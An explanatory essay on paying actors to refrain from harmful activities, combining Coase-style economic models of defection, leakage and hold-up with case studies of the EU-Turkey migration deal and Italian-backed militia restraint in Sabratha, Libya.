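# Paying actors to forgo risky actions: when payment for restraint works and when it fails

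## What a payment for restraint has to achieve

A payment for restraint is money that one party gives another to stop, postpone or scale down a harmful activity. Governments have paid neighbouring states to keep migrant boats from leaving, and conservation programmes pay landowners to leave trees standing. Drug companies have paid rivals to hold back a competing product, though the only "harm" in that case is lost profit for the company that pays. Some proposals would pay developers of the most capable AI models to delay risky releases.

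The mineral-water company Vittel, for example, had a problem with run-off from farms near its spring, which was putting too much nitrate into the water. This endangered both the brand and the company's legal right to call the water "mineral". The run-off was below the legal limit, so the farmers were breaking no rule. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2020) describes how Vittel bought some farms outright and signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers, though some others never signed. Those who did kept nitrogen fertiliser to a minimum in return for an upfront sum, an annual fee, and subsidised labour and advice.

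In this case, Vittel is the payer and each farmer under contract is a payee. The baseline is what the payee would have done without the payment, and additionality is how much the payment changes behaviour from that baseline. Paying a farmer who was about to give up fertiliser anyway would have produced no additionality. Defection means taking the payment and carrying on with the activity, openly or in secret. The annual fee is a form of rental, in which the payer pays for restraint period by period. Buying the farm is a buyout, in which the payer pays once to end the capacity or the right to act. A gatekeeper is a payee who does not cause the harm but controls a passage it must go through, as a coastal state does with migrant boats.

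Nobody can observe a baseline directly, but a comparison group sometimes gives a hint. Japan, downwind of Chinese sulphur emissions, paid for desulphurisation equipment in Chinese coal plants. Plants outside the programme did not adopt the technology, which Deryugina and colleagues take as a sign that the equipment was installed because of Japanese money rather than Chinese concern about air quality.

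### Coase's bargain

The economic case for paying a harmer goes back to Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*. In his example, a farmer and a rancher work neighbouring land with no fence between them. One stray steer destroys $1 of crops a year, two destroy $3, three $6 and four $10. Suppose the rancher owes no compensation and would keep three steers. The farmer would then pay up to $3 a year if the rancher cut the herd to two, up to $5 for a herd of one and up to $6 for no cattle at all. Keeping the third steer would mean forgoing $3, the same amount the rancher would owe for its damage if the law required compensation. Coase concluded that where bargaining costs nothing, the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

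If an activity earns the harmer g and costs the victim H, and H is larger than g, both are better off if the victim pays the harmer any amount between g and H to stop. For example, a rancher whose third steer brings in $2 and destroys $3 of a farmer's crops will give up the steer for, say, $2.50.

Two details of the example matter for real payments. A fence would cost the farmer $9 a year, so the rancher can never extract more than that, however large the herd. The farmer also pays only to remove steers that they believe the rancher would otherwise keep, so a rancher who sees this may buy extra cattle before negotiations in order to be paid for removing them. Coase acknowledged this but treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries that leave the final herd unchanged. The farmer still pays more for the same herd, however, and later payments to curb industrial waste gas and coca crops showed that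 the harm itself can grow.

Laboratory tests have generally supported the Coase theorem. Deryugina and colleagues report that in Hoffman and Spitzer's 1982 experiment, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient when the players knew each other's payoffs and a single player held the right to choose. The rate fell substantially when information was limited or control was joint. But the experimenter enforced every contract, and enforcement is what real payers most often lack. Finland, with Norwegian and Swedish support, spent a decade trying to get sulphur emissions cleaned up in Karelia and on Russia's Kola Peninsula. The effort failed, partly because of post-Soviet chaos and partly because contracts were hard to write and enforce.

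Payment can also be harder to arrange when several victims stand to gain from one harmer's restraint, because each may hope that the others will pay. Four governments overcame this problem on the Rhine, where a French state-owned potash company was dumping chlorides that damaged Dutch farming and drinking water. Under a 1972 agreement, they jointly compensated the company for the profits it lost by cutting emissions, with the Netherlands covering 34% and France 30%. At one point in the dispute, the Netherlands recalled its ambassador to France.

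Some also object on moral grounds that paying people not to do harm rewards the wrong party. Coase replied that the problem is reciprocal, since stopping the rancher harms the rancher. Many people will find this harder to accept for people-smuggling than for cattle. The practical reply is that victims tend to pay when they have no legal claim to enforce, for instance because the harm crosses a border or the law does not count the activity as a nuisance. Engel, Pagiola and Wunder (2008) call this the beneficiary-pays principle in *Designing Payments for Environmental Services in Theory and Practice*, and consider it attractive where the service providers are poor or powerful.

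### Promises and threats

Paying for restraint involves two promises, the payer's to pay and the payee's to hold back. Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, notes that a corporation's "right" to be sued is a power, because a party that nobody can sue has trouble making a promise that others will rely on. Any agreement that leaves an incentive to cheat needs such a promise. Where no court will enforce one, Schelling suggests substitutes. The parties may keep their promises because they expect future dealings to be worth more than the gain from cheating now. They can divide the bargain into instalments, so that neither risks more than one small step at a time. Or they can tie the payment to something visible, even if it is not quite what the payer wants. For example, a politician who cannot see how a bribed voter voted can make payment conditional on winning the election.

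Elsewhere in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling notes that someone who makes a promise has to carry it out when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only when it fails. A threat larger than necessary therefore usually wastes nothing if it works, but when an offer of payment works, the payer loses any money offered beyond what was needed.

Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, draws out the consequences for politics. A bigger threat is more likely to work and therefore less likely to need carrying out. A bigger promise is also more likely to work, and for that very reason more expensive. This is why states enforce ordinary law with penalties: it is far cheaper to punish the few who disobey than to reward the many who obey. By the same reasoning promises look relatively better when the chance of success is poor, since a failed promise costs nothing,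 and Baldwin accordingly expected them to suit international politics better than its practitioners supposed. (The argument holds other things equal. A payer that hands over the money in advance loses the advantage, because it has paid whether or not the promise works.)

Baldwin also uses the word "baseline", but to mean what the other party expects to receive. Someone who expected a $200 bonus does not experience $100 as a reward. Expectations change, so once a party comes to expect a reward, the prospect of losing it can act as a threat. After ten years of annual fees, a payee will see the end of payment as a punishment and may respond accordingly.

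None of this shows that payment is a worse instrument than threats. Eaton and Engers's *Threats and Promises* compares the two as ways for governments to influence conduct abroad, and finds that either can be costly when the parties know too little about each other's costs and benefits.

### The payee's condition

How much must the payer offer? Coase's answer, anything above g, assumes that the payee keeps its word. Suppose instead that it can cheat.

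The payer hands over w at the start of each period, say a year. The activity would earn the payee g a year. A payee that defects by doing the activity anyway collects both. The payer detects the defection at the end of the year with probability q, then stops paying for good, leaving the payee with only g a year. Otherwise, the next payment arrives as usual. The payee values money a year from now at d times the same amount today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

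A year of cheating brings in g. What it puts at risk is the advantage of being inside the deal, w − g a year, from next year onwards. That stream is worth d(w − g)/(1 − d) today, and the payee loses it with probability q. Restraint pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

qd(w − g)/(1 − d) ≥ g

which rearranges to

w ≥ g[1 + (1 − d)/(dq)]

Full compensation, w = g, is therefore never enough. A payee that receives only what it gave up loses nothing when the payments stop, so it may as well take the money and continue the risky action.

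A condition of the same form appears in labour economics. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, ask what wage keeps workers from shirking when the employer catches shirkers only some of the time. The wage has to exceed what the worker could get elsewhere, because otherwise dismissal is no penalty, and the margin has to grow as detection gets less likely. In payment for restraint, restraint takes the place of effort and the end of payment takes the place of dismissal.

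The table gives the least payment that makes restraint worthwhile when g = 10 and d = 0.9. The last column assumes that the payer instead pays at the end of each year, after the inspection, and also withholds that year's payment if the inspection detects cheating. The condition then becomes w ≥ g[d + (1 − d)/q].

| Chance of detection, q | Least payment, paid in advance | Least payment, paid after inspection |
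| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 21.1 | 19.0 |
| 0.05 | 32.2 | 29.0 |

Paying afterwards helps somewhat, but it moves some of the risk to the payee, who must trust the payer to pay. Better detection helps much more. When the payer pays in advance, raising the chance of detection from one in five to certainty saves 4.4 a year, so the payer gains if inspection costs less than that.

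A less patient payee needs a larger payment. One with d = 0.5, perhaps a government that doubts it will survive the next election, needs 20 in advance even if the payer detects every breach. Doubts about the payer have a similar effect. Shapiro and Stiglitz observe that a worker who expects to leave the job anyway might as well cheat, and the same is true of a payee that expects the deal to collapse. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the agreement ends for unrelated reasons, the minimum payment in advance at q = 0.2 rises from 15.6 to 21.7.

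### The payer's ceiling

The payer, for its part, should not pay the full value of the harm. Let H be the harm that the activity would do the payer in a year. The payee might have held back anyway, so H has to be multiplied by a, the probability that it would have acted without the payment. And some of the harm may come back. It can do so by re-routing, when it reaches the payer by a path that the payment does not cover, or by replacement, when another actor takes up the activity that the payee gave up. Leakage, L, is the share of the prevented harm that reappears in either way. The most that the payer should offer is

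H × a × (1 − L)

With H = 40, a = 0.8 and L = 0.5, the ceiling is 16. The harm is four times what the activity earns the payee, which would make a bargain easy in Coase's field example. Here, a deal is barely possible when the chance of detection, q, is 0.2, because the payee needs 15.6 in advance, which leaves 0.4 before legal and inspection costs. At q = 0.1 the payee needs 21.1, so no price suits both sides. The break-even chance of detection is a little under 19%.

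The ceiling can be lower still if the payer has a cheaper way to protect itself. Coase's farmer could use a $9 fence, and other payers might use a water filter or a border patrol.

### Where a deal breaks

Defection, the failure people usually have in mind, follows when w falls short of the payee's condition. A deal that was sound when signed can still fail this way. If a higher price for what the payee has stopped producing raises g from 10 to 11, the minimum payment at q = 0.2 rises to 17.1, and a previously honest payee who receives less than that has a reason to cheat.

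Re-routing and replacement can happen even when the payee fully keeps its promise, so inspectors who watch only the payee will report a success while the payer still suffers the harm. If L is 0.75 instead of 0.5, the ceiling in the example drops to 8, which is less than the activity earns, and even perfect inspection cannot make the deal work. The payment can itself raise L, because removing one supplier from a profitable trade leaves more of the profit for the next supplier.

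The payer can also pay to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. If a is 0.5, the ceiling is 10 and the deal in the example wastes money, even though the payee holds back every year. The problem is worse when a payer makes the same offer to many payees, because those who never meant to act give up nothing by accepting and are likely to accept first. A payer that suspects a payee never meant to act may prefer to wait to see whether it holds back for free. The economist Bård Harstad has modelled a buyer that waits in this way, and the model is relevant to Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground.

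Another problem is hold-up, in which a payee demands more money by threatening to resume the harm. In the example, the payer allowed for a one-in-five chance that the payee would not have acted. If the payee credibly threatens to act unless it is paid more, it removes that doubt, and the most the payer would pay rises from 16 to 20. The payee's position is even stronger if the payer has neglected its own defences while paying. A gatekeeper is well placed to make such a threat because it may lose very little by opening the gate.

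A buyout can prevent hold-up and much defection, since a payee without the capacity to act has nothing to resume, but only if the capacity really is gone and the payee cannot quietly rebuild it. That is easier to arrange with a fishing permit than with technical knowledge. A buyout can also be cheaper. At d = 0.9, a payment of 100 today compensates the payee for giving up 10 a year for good, whereas a rental of 15.6 a year, paid in advance for ever, costs the payer about 156 in present value. However, the buyer pays for every future year at the outset, before finding out how large L will be. If a replacement turns up, the buyer has to start again with the replacement, whereas a payer that rents can stop paying the original payee.

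## The European Union's payments to Turkey to stop migrant crossings

In 2015 more than a million people reached Europe by sea or on foot without prior authorisation. Most crossed from Turkey to Greece and went on through the Western Balkans, mainly to Germany. EU governments considered these arrivals a harm, though that is open to argument, and were willing to pay to prevent them. Much of the migration came from the war in Syria, but Turkey was a gatekeeper because the boats left from its shores.

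The European Council's *EU-Turkey statement, 18 March 2016* (2016) sets out the bargain. The EU had already promised €3 billion for refugees in Turkey, and it agreed to add another €3 billion by the end of 2018, "provided the above commitments are met". It also offered to lift visa requirements for Turkish citizens by the end of June 2016, if Turkey met all the benchmarks, and to re-energise the talks on Turkey's accession to the EU.

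Turkey agreed to take back migrants who crossed to the Greek islands from 20 March onwards and either did not apply for asylum or had their claims rejected. It also agreed to prevent new land and sea routes from opening. For every Syrian sent back, the EU would take in another Syrian directly from Turkey, up to about 72,000 people. Those who had never tried to enter the EU irregularly had priority, so a Syrian who paid a smuggler for the crossing risked being returned to Turkey and put at the end of the queue.

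Parts of this design helped protect the EU against Turkey breaking the deal. The EU could count arrivals in Greece, so it would soon notice if Turkey stopped trying to prevent crossings, and Turkey stood to lose the second €3 billion, which the EU had held back. But no court would enforce the deal. When asylum seekers challenged the EU-Turkey Statement, the EU's General Court held in 2017 that it had no jurisdiction because the Statement was not an act of an EU institution.

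The payment was also unusual because much of the money never reached the Turkish government. The European Court of Auditors' *The Facility for Refugees in Turkey* (2024) describes how the European Commission selected projects for UN agencies, charities, development banks and Turkish ministries to carry out. The largest item, almost €1.9 billion, covered refugees' basic needs. Turkey's government gained only to the extent that the aid replaced its own spending or eased tensions in the towns where refugees lived, so €6 billion overstates its payment for restraint. The arrangement also weakened the EU's leverage, because if Turkey broke the deal, the EU's sanction would be to cut off money for food and schooling, which would give refugees a further reason to leave for Europe.

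### Promises kept and broken

The EU kept its financial promise, but slowly. By the end of 2023 the Commission had committed the full €6 billion to contracts, and by the time of the auditors' report it had paid out more than €5 billion. Projects under the first tranche were due to finish by mid-2021, but the deadline slipped to June 2025.

Turkish citizens still need visas. Turkey had not met several of the 72 benchmarks by the June 2016 deadline. One required it to narrow its terrorism law, which it refused to do after the attempted coup that July. Each side could therefore say the other had failed first. Ten years later, Euronews (2026) listed visa liberalisation among the topics of another round of EU–Turkey talks. In the meantime, a Commission decision has made multiple-entry visas easier for Turkish travellers to get, a smaller concession that both sides welcomed in the *Joint statement*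 published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

Turkey's accession to the EU has stalled. It cannot restart without tangible progress on the rule of law, according to the *2025 Commission report on Türkiye*, a resolution the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 by 381 votes to 107, with 171 abstentions.

The plan was to resettle one person for each person returned, but resettlements far exceeded returns. Greece sent back only a little over 2,100 people before March 2020, when Turkey stopped accepting returns, citing the pandemic. Greek officials had to examine each asylum claim individually, and appeal bodies at first often refused to treat Turkey as a safe country. According to the Council of the EU, member states resettled just over 44,000 people from Turkey between April 2016 and December 2025. The European Commission (2024) had already counted almost 41,000 of them by January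 2024. Member states suspended the scheme after the Syrian regime fell in December 2024.

Turkey's main promise was to stop the boats, and early results looked impressive. Arrivals on the Greek islands fell from 26,878 in the three weeks before the new rules took effect to 5,847 in the three weeks after.

### Who stopped crossing and who changed route

A fall in crossings from Turkey could mean that people stayed where they were or that they found another way in. *Revolving Doors* (Mesnard, Savatic and colleagues, 2024) tried to distinguish the two using monthly counts of detected crossings from Frontex, the EU's border agency, which records the nationality and route of each. It compared the 12 months on either side of March 2016 for the 25 most common nationalities on four routes: the eastern Mediterranean (mainly Turkey to Greece and Bulgaria), the central Mediterranean (Libya and Tunisia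 to Italy and Malta), the western Mediterranean and the Western Balkans. Frontex counts crossings rather than people, so someone who entered Greece, left the EU and re-entered through Hungary may appear twice.

The study also separates people who would probably have received asylum from those who would not. For each nationality and year, Mesnard and colleagues calculated the average rate at which 31 European states accepted asylum claims, giving more weight to states that decided more cases. They classed a nationality's crossings as "likely refugees" if the rate was 75% or higher, and as "likely irregular migrants" otherwise. The 75% cutoff comes from EU policy on relocating asylum seekers. It is crude, because a nationality with a 74% acceptance rate counts entirely as irregular even though about three in four applicants would get protection. However, the results also hold with a cutoff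 of 60.6%.

They estimated the effects in three ways: counting every nationality equally, giving larger flows more weight, and using those same weights but excluding Syrians, who made up 54% of crossings on the eastern route in the period.

| Version of the estimate | Likely irregular migrants, eastern route | Likely irregular migrants, central route | Likely refugees, central route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
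| Unweighted | −81% | +1,249% | +508% |
| Weighted | −72% | +1,564% | no significant change |
| Weighted, without Syrians | −77% | +2,169% | +250% |

Likely refugees on the eastern route do not appear in the table because none of the three versions shows a significant change for them.

The rise on the central route was also larger for likely irregular migrants from countries far from that route, at an unweighted estimate of 1,393%, against 384% for those from nearby countries. This makes sense if switching to a different coast adds little to an already long journey. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that refugees, by contrast, may have less time to plan, fewer contacts along other routes, or more confidence that Europe will not send them back. They did not test these explanations against each other.

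The four-digit percentages are relative changes, so they don't show that large numbers of people moved from Turkey to Libya. For each nationality in each month, the statistical model measures crossings on the central route relative to crossings on the eastern route. Suppose that 100 people of some nationality crossed from Turkey each month and 10 from Libya, and that crossings from Turkey then fell to 20 while those from Libya stayed at 10. Crossings from Libya would have gone from a tenth of those from Turkey to a half, and the estimated increase would be 400%, even though nobody had moved to Libya. Low starting numbers push the percentages up further, as Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge in a note.

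A payer that wanted fewer arrivals overall, however, did not lose most of the deal's benefit to the Italian route. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, counted about 857,000 sea arrivals in Greece in 2015 and 173,000 in 2016, a drop of roughly 683,000. Arrivals in Italy rose by about 27,600, from about 154,000 to 181,000. Even if all of these extra people had switched from the Turkish route, leakage would have been about 4% of the drop in Greece. This figure is rough because nobody knows how many people would have used either route without the deal, and most people who landed in Italy were Africans who might never have considered Turkey. For a payer concerned mainly with people who had no claim to asylum, leakage was presumably higher, since they were a minority of arrivals in 2015 and were the ones who changed route.

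### Were refugees blocked?

Mesnard and colleagues write in their abstract that the policy "primarily blocked likely refugees", which is hard to reconcile with their own findings. Their estimates show no significant change in likely refugees on the route from Turkey, and they conclude later in the paper that Syrians kept crossing into Greece.

The confusion probably arises from how the model separates the effects of border policy from those of events in each country of origin, such as a worsening war in Syria. It uses only the way a nationality's crossings divide between routes. If Syrian crossings drop on every route at once, the model attributes the drop to events in Syria. Because few Syrians had an alternative to the route through Turkey and the Balkans, a policy that kept nearly all of them in Turkey could produce an estimate close to zero.

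The raw counts suggest that this is roughly what happened. UNHCR recorded only about 22,000 sea arrivals in Greece in the last nine months of 2016, against more than 840,000 in the same months of 2015. Those totals include every nationality, so Syrian arrivals must also have fallen sharply. Most Syrians were probably "blocked", although the regression does not establish this. Some still crossed, but they found it harder to claim asylum in Greece.

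### The Balkan borders

Turkey may not have caused the fall in arrivals. Arrivals in Greece peaked at about 212,000 in October 2015, then dropped to 109,000 in December and 57,000 in February 2016, before the Statement. In 2016 the legal scholar Thomas Spijkerboer cited this trend to argue that the deal had done little. Governments along the Balkan route were also closing their borders during this period. In November 2015 they began to admit only Syrians, Iraqis and Afghans. They excluded Afghans in February and closed the route to everyone on 8 and 9 March, less than two weeks before the Statement began to apply to new arrivals on 20 March. Migrants who could no longer get from Greece to Germany had much less reason to pay for a boat to Greece.

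The Mesnard study cannot rule this out, because the final closure and the Statement fall in the same month and the model has no separate term for the Balkan borders. The pattern across nationalities does not help either, because the border closures would have produced much the same pattern. From November onwards, Moroccans and Pakistanis could expect guards at the North Macedonian border to stop them but let Syrians through, so people from countries with low acceptance rates were the first to have reason to try Italy instead. A causal estimate would also require the routes to have followed similar trends before March 2016. Mesnard and colleagues say that they did not, and call their results descriptive for that reason.

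Some evidence suggests that the deal did reduce crossings. Crossings always fall in winter, and the 57,000 arrivals in February 2016 were still about twenty times the number a year earlier. Arrivals had climbed steeply from March in 2015, but in 2016 they fell to under 4,000 in April and under 2,000 in May. The Balkan closure came in the middle of the three-week period in which almost 27,000 people reached the islands, so at least some were still setting out after it. However, news of a closed border takes time to spread, and nobody can say how many people would have come in April without the deal.

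The two policies probably reinforced each other. Closed borders made Greece a worse destination, and Turkish patrols made it harder to reach. The payer's ceiling depends on the probability that the harm would have occurred without the payment. In March 2016 that probability was well below one, but the EU could not have known this and paid as if it were close to one. Still, the Balkan governments had shown that the EU could block migrants without Turkey's help, which became important in 2020.

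### The opening of the border in 2020

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened to open the border both before and after the deal. According to leaked minutes of a meeting in November 2015, he told EU leaders that Turkey could put refugees on buses to Greece and Bulgaria at any time. In October 2019, when European governments criticised a Turkish offensive in northern Syria, he threatened to send them 3.6 million refugees.

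He carried out the threat on a small scale in 2020. On 27 February, air strikes in Syria's Idlib province killed at least 33 Turkish soldiers. Turkish officials announced that they would no longer stop refugees from leaving for Europe, and within days thousands of people had gathered at the land border with Greece, some on buses the authorities had provided. Greek police and soldiers drove them back with tear gas and water cannon, and Greece suspended new asylum applications for a month. EU leaders flew to the border to support the Greek government and promised it up to €700 million. Turkey closed its side of the border in mid-March as the coronavirus spread, and moved the remaining people away later that month.

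The episode is some evidence that Turkish controls had been holding people back, because thousands set off as soon as they heard the controls were gone, even though the Balkan route was still officially closed. The evidence is imperfect because the Turkish government encouraged them to go and some believed Greece had opened its border too.

Turkey's gains are harder to establish. The European Court of Auditors records that Turkey asked for more money in March 2019, almost a year before it opened the border. In early 2020 the Commission agreed to a further €535 million, mainly to keep cash payments to refugees going, and in 2021 the EU added €3 billion for the years to 2023. This could be hold-up, since Turkey demanded more, showed that it could resume the harm, and got more. But the EU had reason to renew the funding anyway, because the first €6 billion was running out while Turkey still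 hosted more than three million Syrians. If the threat had an effect, it may have made the EU less inclined to haggle. The EU did not stop the payments to punish the breach.

Turkey also got little of the European support in Syria that it most wanted that month. Its threat to let migrants cross was weaker than it looked because Greece could defend the land border. Like Coase's farmer, the EU could rely on a fence instead. The border defenses held in 2020, at least for a few weeks, but the people on the other side suffered badly.

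In *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010), Kelly Greenhill identified more than 50 cases since 1951 in which a government created or threatened a wave of migration to extract concessions, and judged that nearly three-quarters of these attempts at least partly succeeded. She argues that liberal democracies make good targets because their citizens disagree about whether to admit refugees, and because their governments can be accused of hypocrisy if they turn people away. The true success rate of such threats is probably lower, since threats that the target quietly ignores leave little record.

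Gerasimos Tsourapas, in *The Syrian Refugee Crisis and Foreign Policy Decision-Making in Jordan, Lebanon, and Turkey* (2019), uses the term "refugee rentier states" for states that use their position as hosts of refugees to earn income. Jordan and Lebanon offered co-operation in return for aid, which he calls back-scratching, whereas Turkey relied on threats, which he calls blackmail. He attributes the difference to the number of refugees each country hosted and to how important its leaders thought their country was to the states they were bargaining with. By that reasoning, a payer that depends on one country for several years encourages that country to make threats, because each year of dependence confirms its importance.

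The charge of blackmail may be unfair to Turkey, which has housed more refugees than any EU country and has spent large sums of its own on them. When the Commission proposed in 2019 to plan for a "sustainable transition" in which Turkey would gradually take over the projects, Turkish representatives objected to the term and asked for "fair burden sharing" instead. Evidently, many in Brussels saw the money as a temporary payment for help with a crisis, while the Turkish government saw it as Europe's overdue share of a permanent cost. A payee that believes it is owed the money will regard any reduction as a breach. Mesnard and colleagues write that such agreements usually reflect the greater power of the destination states, even where a transit state has leverage, and critics have described them as a form of postcolonial domination.

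### Payments and crossings up to late 2026

The EU's payments began as a two-part response to an emergency and now have no agreed end. The Facility's €6 billion, the €535 million, the €3 billion for 2021–2023 and about €2 billion from the EU's regular fund for candidate countries total roughly €11.5 billion. In December 2024 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced another €1 billion in Ankara. Humanitarian aid has since become a small part of the total, at €20 million for 2026 according to The Brussels Times' *EU commits €20m aid to Turkey refugees as crisis deepens post-quakes*, although longer-term support continues from other budgets.

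Crossings from Turkey never returned to their 2015 level, but they continued. The European Commission counted 39,619 irregular arrivals from Turkey in the first ten months of 2023, 15% more than in the same period of 2022. Sea arrivals from Turkey fell by 63% in Italy and more than tripled in Greece. For years, people sailing from Turkey had been bypassing Greece and going straight to Italy, one of the new routes that Turkey had agreed to prevent. In 2023, many of them seem to have switched back to Greece.

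Since then, total crossings on the eastern Mediterranean route have become a poor measure of what Turkey does, because they include boats from Libya to Crete. Frontex's *EU external borders irregular crossings fall by a quarter* (2025) reports that detections on the route were down 30% for January to November 2025, to nearly 46,200, while those between Libya and Crete were up 260%. Frontex's *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 37%* (2026) reports that Libya–Crete accounted for more than half of the roughly 16,600 crossings on the route in the first half of 2026. That leaves at most about 8,000 over six months for the Turkish land border, the Aegean islands and Cyprus combined. At the height of the crisis in 2015, that many people sometimes landed on the islands in a single day.

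The pattern continued through the autumn. Frontex's *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 29%* (2026) reports about 38,200 crossings on the eastern route from January to October, 12% fewer than a year earlier, with Libya–Crete still the busiest section. UNHCR figures in Deutschlandfunk's *Griechische Inseln* (2026) show that almost 25,000 people had reached Crete and nearby Gavdos by late November, compared with about 20,200 in all of 2025.

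Some of this may be re-routing, but the main nationalities on the eastern route in 2026 were Sudanese, Bangladeshi and Afghan. Sudanese people fleeing the war that began in 2023 have a much shorter journey through Libya than through Turkey, and would probably have gone that way whatever Turkey did.

The low number of crossings from Turkey does not prove that the EU's payments still work, because fewer people now want to leave. The number of registered refugees in Turkey fell from more than four million at the end of 2023 to about 2.3 million by 2026, after large numbers of Syrians went home. The payments therefore prevent fewer crossings than they did, and Turkey has less leverage when it threatens to let migrants through. EU officials nevertheless remain satisfied. In *Status of EU-Türkiye migration cooperation* (2025), a paper available from Statewatch, the chair of the Facility's steering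 committee maintains that the Statement "continues to deliver tangible results".

### The cost to refugees and the case for the deal

A payment that succeeds in buying restraint can still wrong people outside the deal. The most serious criticism of the Statement is that many of the people it kept out had a right to protection. Mesnard and colleagues estimate that likely refugees made about three-quarters of the crossings in 2015, and international law does not forbid crossing a border without permission in order to seek asylum. They call the result "neo-refoulement", in which states avoid the ban on returning refugees to danger by preventing them from arriving.

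People who reached the Greek islands often waited there for months or years, because the returns plan required them to stay while officials examined their claims. In early 2020 the Moria camp on Lesbos held close to 20,000 people in a space meant for about 3,000. Those who remained in Turkey had limited rights. Turkey applies the Refugee Convention in full only to Europeans, so Syrians received temporary protection and most others could at best hope to stay until a third country took them. Those who switched to the central Mediterranean route faced a longer and far deadlier crossing.

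Defenders of the deal argue first that it reduced drownings. The International Organization for Migration recorded about 800 deaths in the eastern Mediterranean in 2015 and about 60 in 2017. They add that Europe gave poor refugees in Turkey cash, schooling and health care on a scale it rarely matches elsewhere, and flew more than 44,000 people to safety. Gerald Knaus, whose think tank, the European Stability Initiative, promoted the plan before governments adopted it, has argued that without the deal Europe would probably have closed its borders anyway and offered nothing in return. The Balkan governments' border closures in early 2016 support this argument.

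The auditors' findings partly support the claim about aid. They found that the projects met real needs and delivered most of what they had planned. But they also found that the Commission had not systematically checked whether costs were reasonable and had measured outputs more often than effects. They could not tell whether the education money had helped Syrian children do better at school, because the Turkish education ministry would not release the figures.

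The claim about drownings depends on how much of the fall in crossings the deal caused and how many people then died elsewhere. Knaus's argument also depends on Europe keeping its side of the deal, including large-scale resettlement once crossings had fallen. The Statement provided for this through a voluntary admission scheme, which would begin once irregular crossings had been "substantially and sustainably reduced". Crossings fell within weeks, but member states never put the scheme into operation.

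## Payments in Libya and Niger, where the payee was replaced

European governments also sought restraint from gatekeepers who, unlike Turkey's government, could not expect to control their territory from one year to the next. In Sabratha, a Libyan smuggling port, rivals drove out a militia in 2017 only weeks after it began holding back boats. In Niger, soldiers overthrew the elected government in 2023 and four months later repealed its law against transporting migrants.

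### Sabratha in 2017

Italy had already lost one Libyan payee in 2011, when rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. Italy had signed a treaty with him in 2008 that let Italian ships turn boats back to Libya, and two years later he demanded billions of euros a year to keep Africans out of Europe. After his overthrow, Italy had to make a new agreement with the authorities that followed (Martini and Megerisi 2023, *Road to nowhere*).

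By 2017 nobody controlled the whole Libyan coast. About 160,000 people had crossed from Libya to Italy in 2016, and Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, noted that the first half of 2017 pointed to a further rise of 20%. In February 2017, Italy signed a memorandum with the UN-backed government in Tripoli to strengthen Libya's border guards and coastguard. Italy's interior minister, Marco Minniti, then toured Libya and saw how weak that government was. According to Martini and Megerisi, he bypassed it and negotiated with militias.

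One of the strongest militias in Sabratha was the Anas al-Dabbashi brigade, also called al-Ammu ("the uncle"), whose leader, Ahmed al-Dabbashi, was a major smuggler. That summer, as is well documented, the brigade and an allied unit, Brigade 48, stopped boats from leaving. In an early report, Libyan Express' *Armed group from Libya’s Sabratha is stopping immigration boats in the Mediterranean*, local sources described a detention centre that the armed group ran for people it had turned back or taken from smugglers.

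Sources disagree about who paid for this. *Backed by Italy, Libya enlists militias to stop migrants* (2017), an Associated Press story from late August carried by Arab News, quotes militia and security officials who said that Tripoli had paid the militias under a deal backed by Italy. In Egypt Independent's version of the story, a spokesman for al-Ammu described a "verbal" agreement with both governments, made about a month earlier, and said that the militias received equipment, boats and salaries. Italy's foreign ministry replied that the government "does not deal with traffickers", The Peninsula reported. A militia member told The New Arab about talks on an amnesty and a future as ordinary police, but denied reports that Italy's secret services had paid Dabbashi €5 million. In *Armed Sabrathans crack down on migrant smuggling says mayor* (Harrison, 2017), Sabratha's mayor says instead that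 the patrols came from the Operations Room, a force set up to fight Islamic State in the town.

Some of these statements are compatible. Italy could have supported Tripoli, and Tripoli could have paid the militias, without any Italian official paying a smuggler. The claim that Italy paid directly has the weakest support. It is much more likely that the brigade expected some reward, even if only jobs and legal status. An amnesty may be worth more than cash to a man at risk of prosecution. The UN Security Council nevertheless put Dabbashi under sanctions for people-trafficking in June 2018.

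### How much the militia's restraint achieved

According to Crisis Group, crossings in July 2017 were half the number of a year earlier, and crossings in August were a fifth of the number in August 2016. (The 86% drop reported in Fox News' *Backed by Italy, Libya enlists militias to stop migrants* is slightly too large, because it compares part of August 2017 with all of August 2016.) The militia was only one possible cause. The Fox News story also mentions rough seas, and The Guardian (2017) reported that an Italian-trained coastguard was turning back 60% of the boats. If the spokesman dated the agreement with the militia correctly, it also came too late to explain most of the fall in July.

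Crossings did not rebound after the Dabbashi brigade lost Sabratha. Arrivals on the central Mediterranean route were almost 100,000 lower in 2018 than in 2017. Either the coastguard and deals in other towns mattered more than the brigade, or Sabratha's new rulers also stopped boats from leaving. Either way, Italy's gains did not depend on the brigade staying in power.

Some people changed route. Martini and Megerisi blame the Libyan deals for turning the western Mediterranean into the main route to Europe in 2018, when arrivals from Morocco more than doubled. Frontex's count on that route rose by about 34,000, so leakage was at most about a third of the fall in arrivals in Italy. It was probably much lower, because many of those who reached Spain were Moroccans, who had little reason to travel through Libya. Crossings to Spain had also been rising before the summer of 2017.

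The 2017 deals did not cover eastern Libya. From 2020, Saddam Haftar, a son of the commander who rules the region, oversaw the gradual growth of new smuggling routes there. By 2023, more than half of the people reaching Italy from Libya had used these routes.

### A position worth fighting for

The fighting in Sabratha began in mid-September 2017. All the militias nominally supported the government in Tripoli, which controlled none of them, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's entry *Anas al-Dabbashi Brigade, Brigade 48*. The Operations Room and its allies took the town within weeks. The German broadcaster DW reported that the winners said they had found more than 4,000 migrants in various places around Sabratha, where the clashes had reportedly trapped them.

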